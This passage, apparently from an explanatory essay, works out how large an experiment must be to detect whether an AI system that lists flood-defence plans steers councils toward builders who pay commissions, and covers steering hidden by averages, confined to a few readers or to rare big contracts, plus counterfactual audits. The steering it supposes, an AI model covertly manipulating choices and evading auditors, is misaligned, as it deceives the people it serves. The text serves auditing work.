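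n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The test therefore needs about 3,120 people in total. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take about 380 people per group, but detecting the average 1.4-point effect of the government nudges described earlier would take about 20,000 per group. The Behavioural Insights Team tested several ways of describing a switch to a greener pension on 1,560 people in total. If they were split into four equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect shifts of about ten points but not five.

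A test that finds no difference doesn't rule out steering. With 1,560 people per group and equal results, the true shift could still be up to about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. Far fewer than 3,000 councils are choosing flood defences at any one time, so most participants would be volunteers making a pretend decision. They may read less carefully than councillors or have weaker preferences.

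### Steering that an average can hide

Comparing overall shares can miss steering that the system tailors to individuals. Suppose the system promotes the embankment to half of its readers and the pumping station to the other half, according to which builder pays more in each area. Promotion raises a reader's chance of choosing the promoted plan from 50% to 60%. Each plan's overall share stays at 50%, the same as with no promotion.

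Researchers can test for this by measuring how often people choose the plan that pays the owner most, whichever plan that is. That share would rise from 50% to 60%. If researchers don't know which plans pay, they can show some readers a display the system made for someone else. If readers choose differently with their own displays than with other people's, that would show that tailoring matters, although the displays may also differ for innocent reasons, such as a steeper river bank.

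The system may also tailor its display to only a few people. If it moves 2% of readers by 40 points and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is 0.8 points, and a test would need about 61,000 people per group to detect it. Researchers could test the susceptible readers separately if they could identify them, but the system may have found them through a pattern in its data that nobody else has noticed.

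Steering is even harder to detect when it is limited to rare decisions. A system rewarded with commissions has most to gain from the largest contracts. If it steers one decision in 1,000 and shifts that choice by 50 percentage points, the average shift is 0.05 points. Detecting that in ordinary use would take about 16 million decisions per group. A test limited to large contracts would need only about 55 per group to detect a shift from 50% to 75%. But a town may choose flood defences once in a generation, so collecting those 110 decisions could take years. Mock contracts are quicker to arrange, but they may lack the details that lead the system to steer.

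Auditors can check some rare cases, such as a single large contract, without testing the list on readers. Before the council sees the list, they can give the system the same plans twice, changing only the commission each builder pays. If the list changes, the commission affects the display. The check doesn't show how many people the change would sway, and it finds only the influences that the auditors think to vary.
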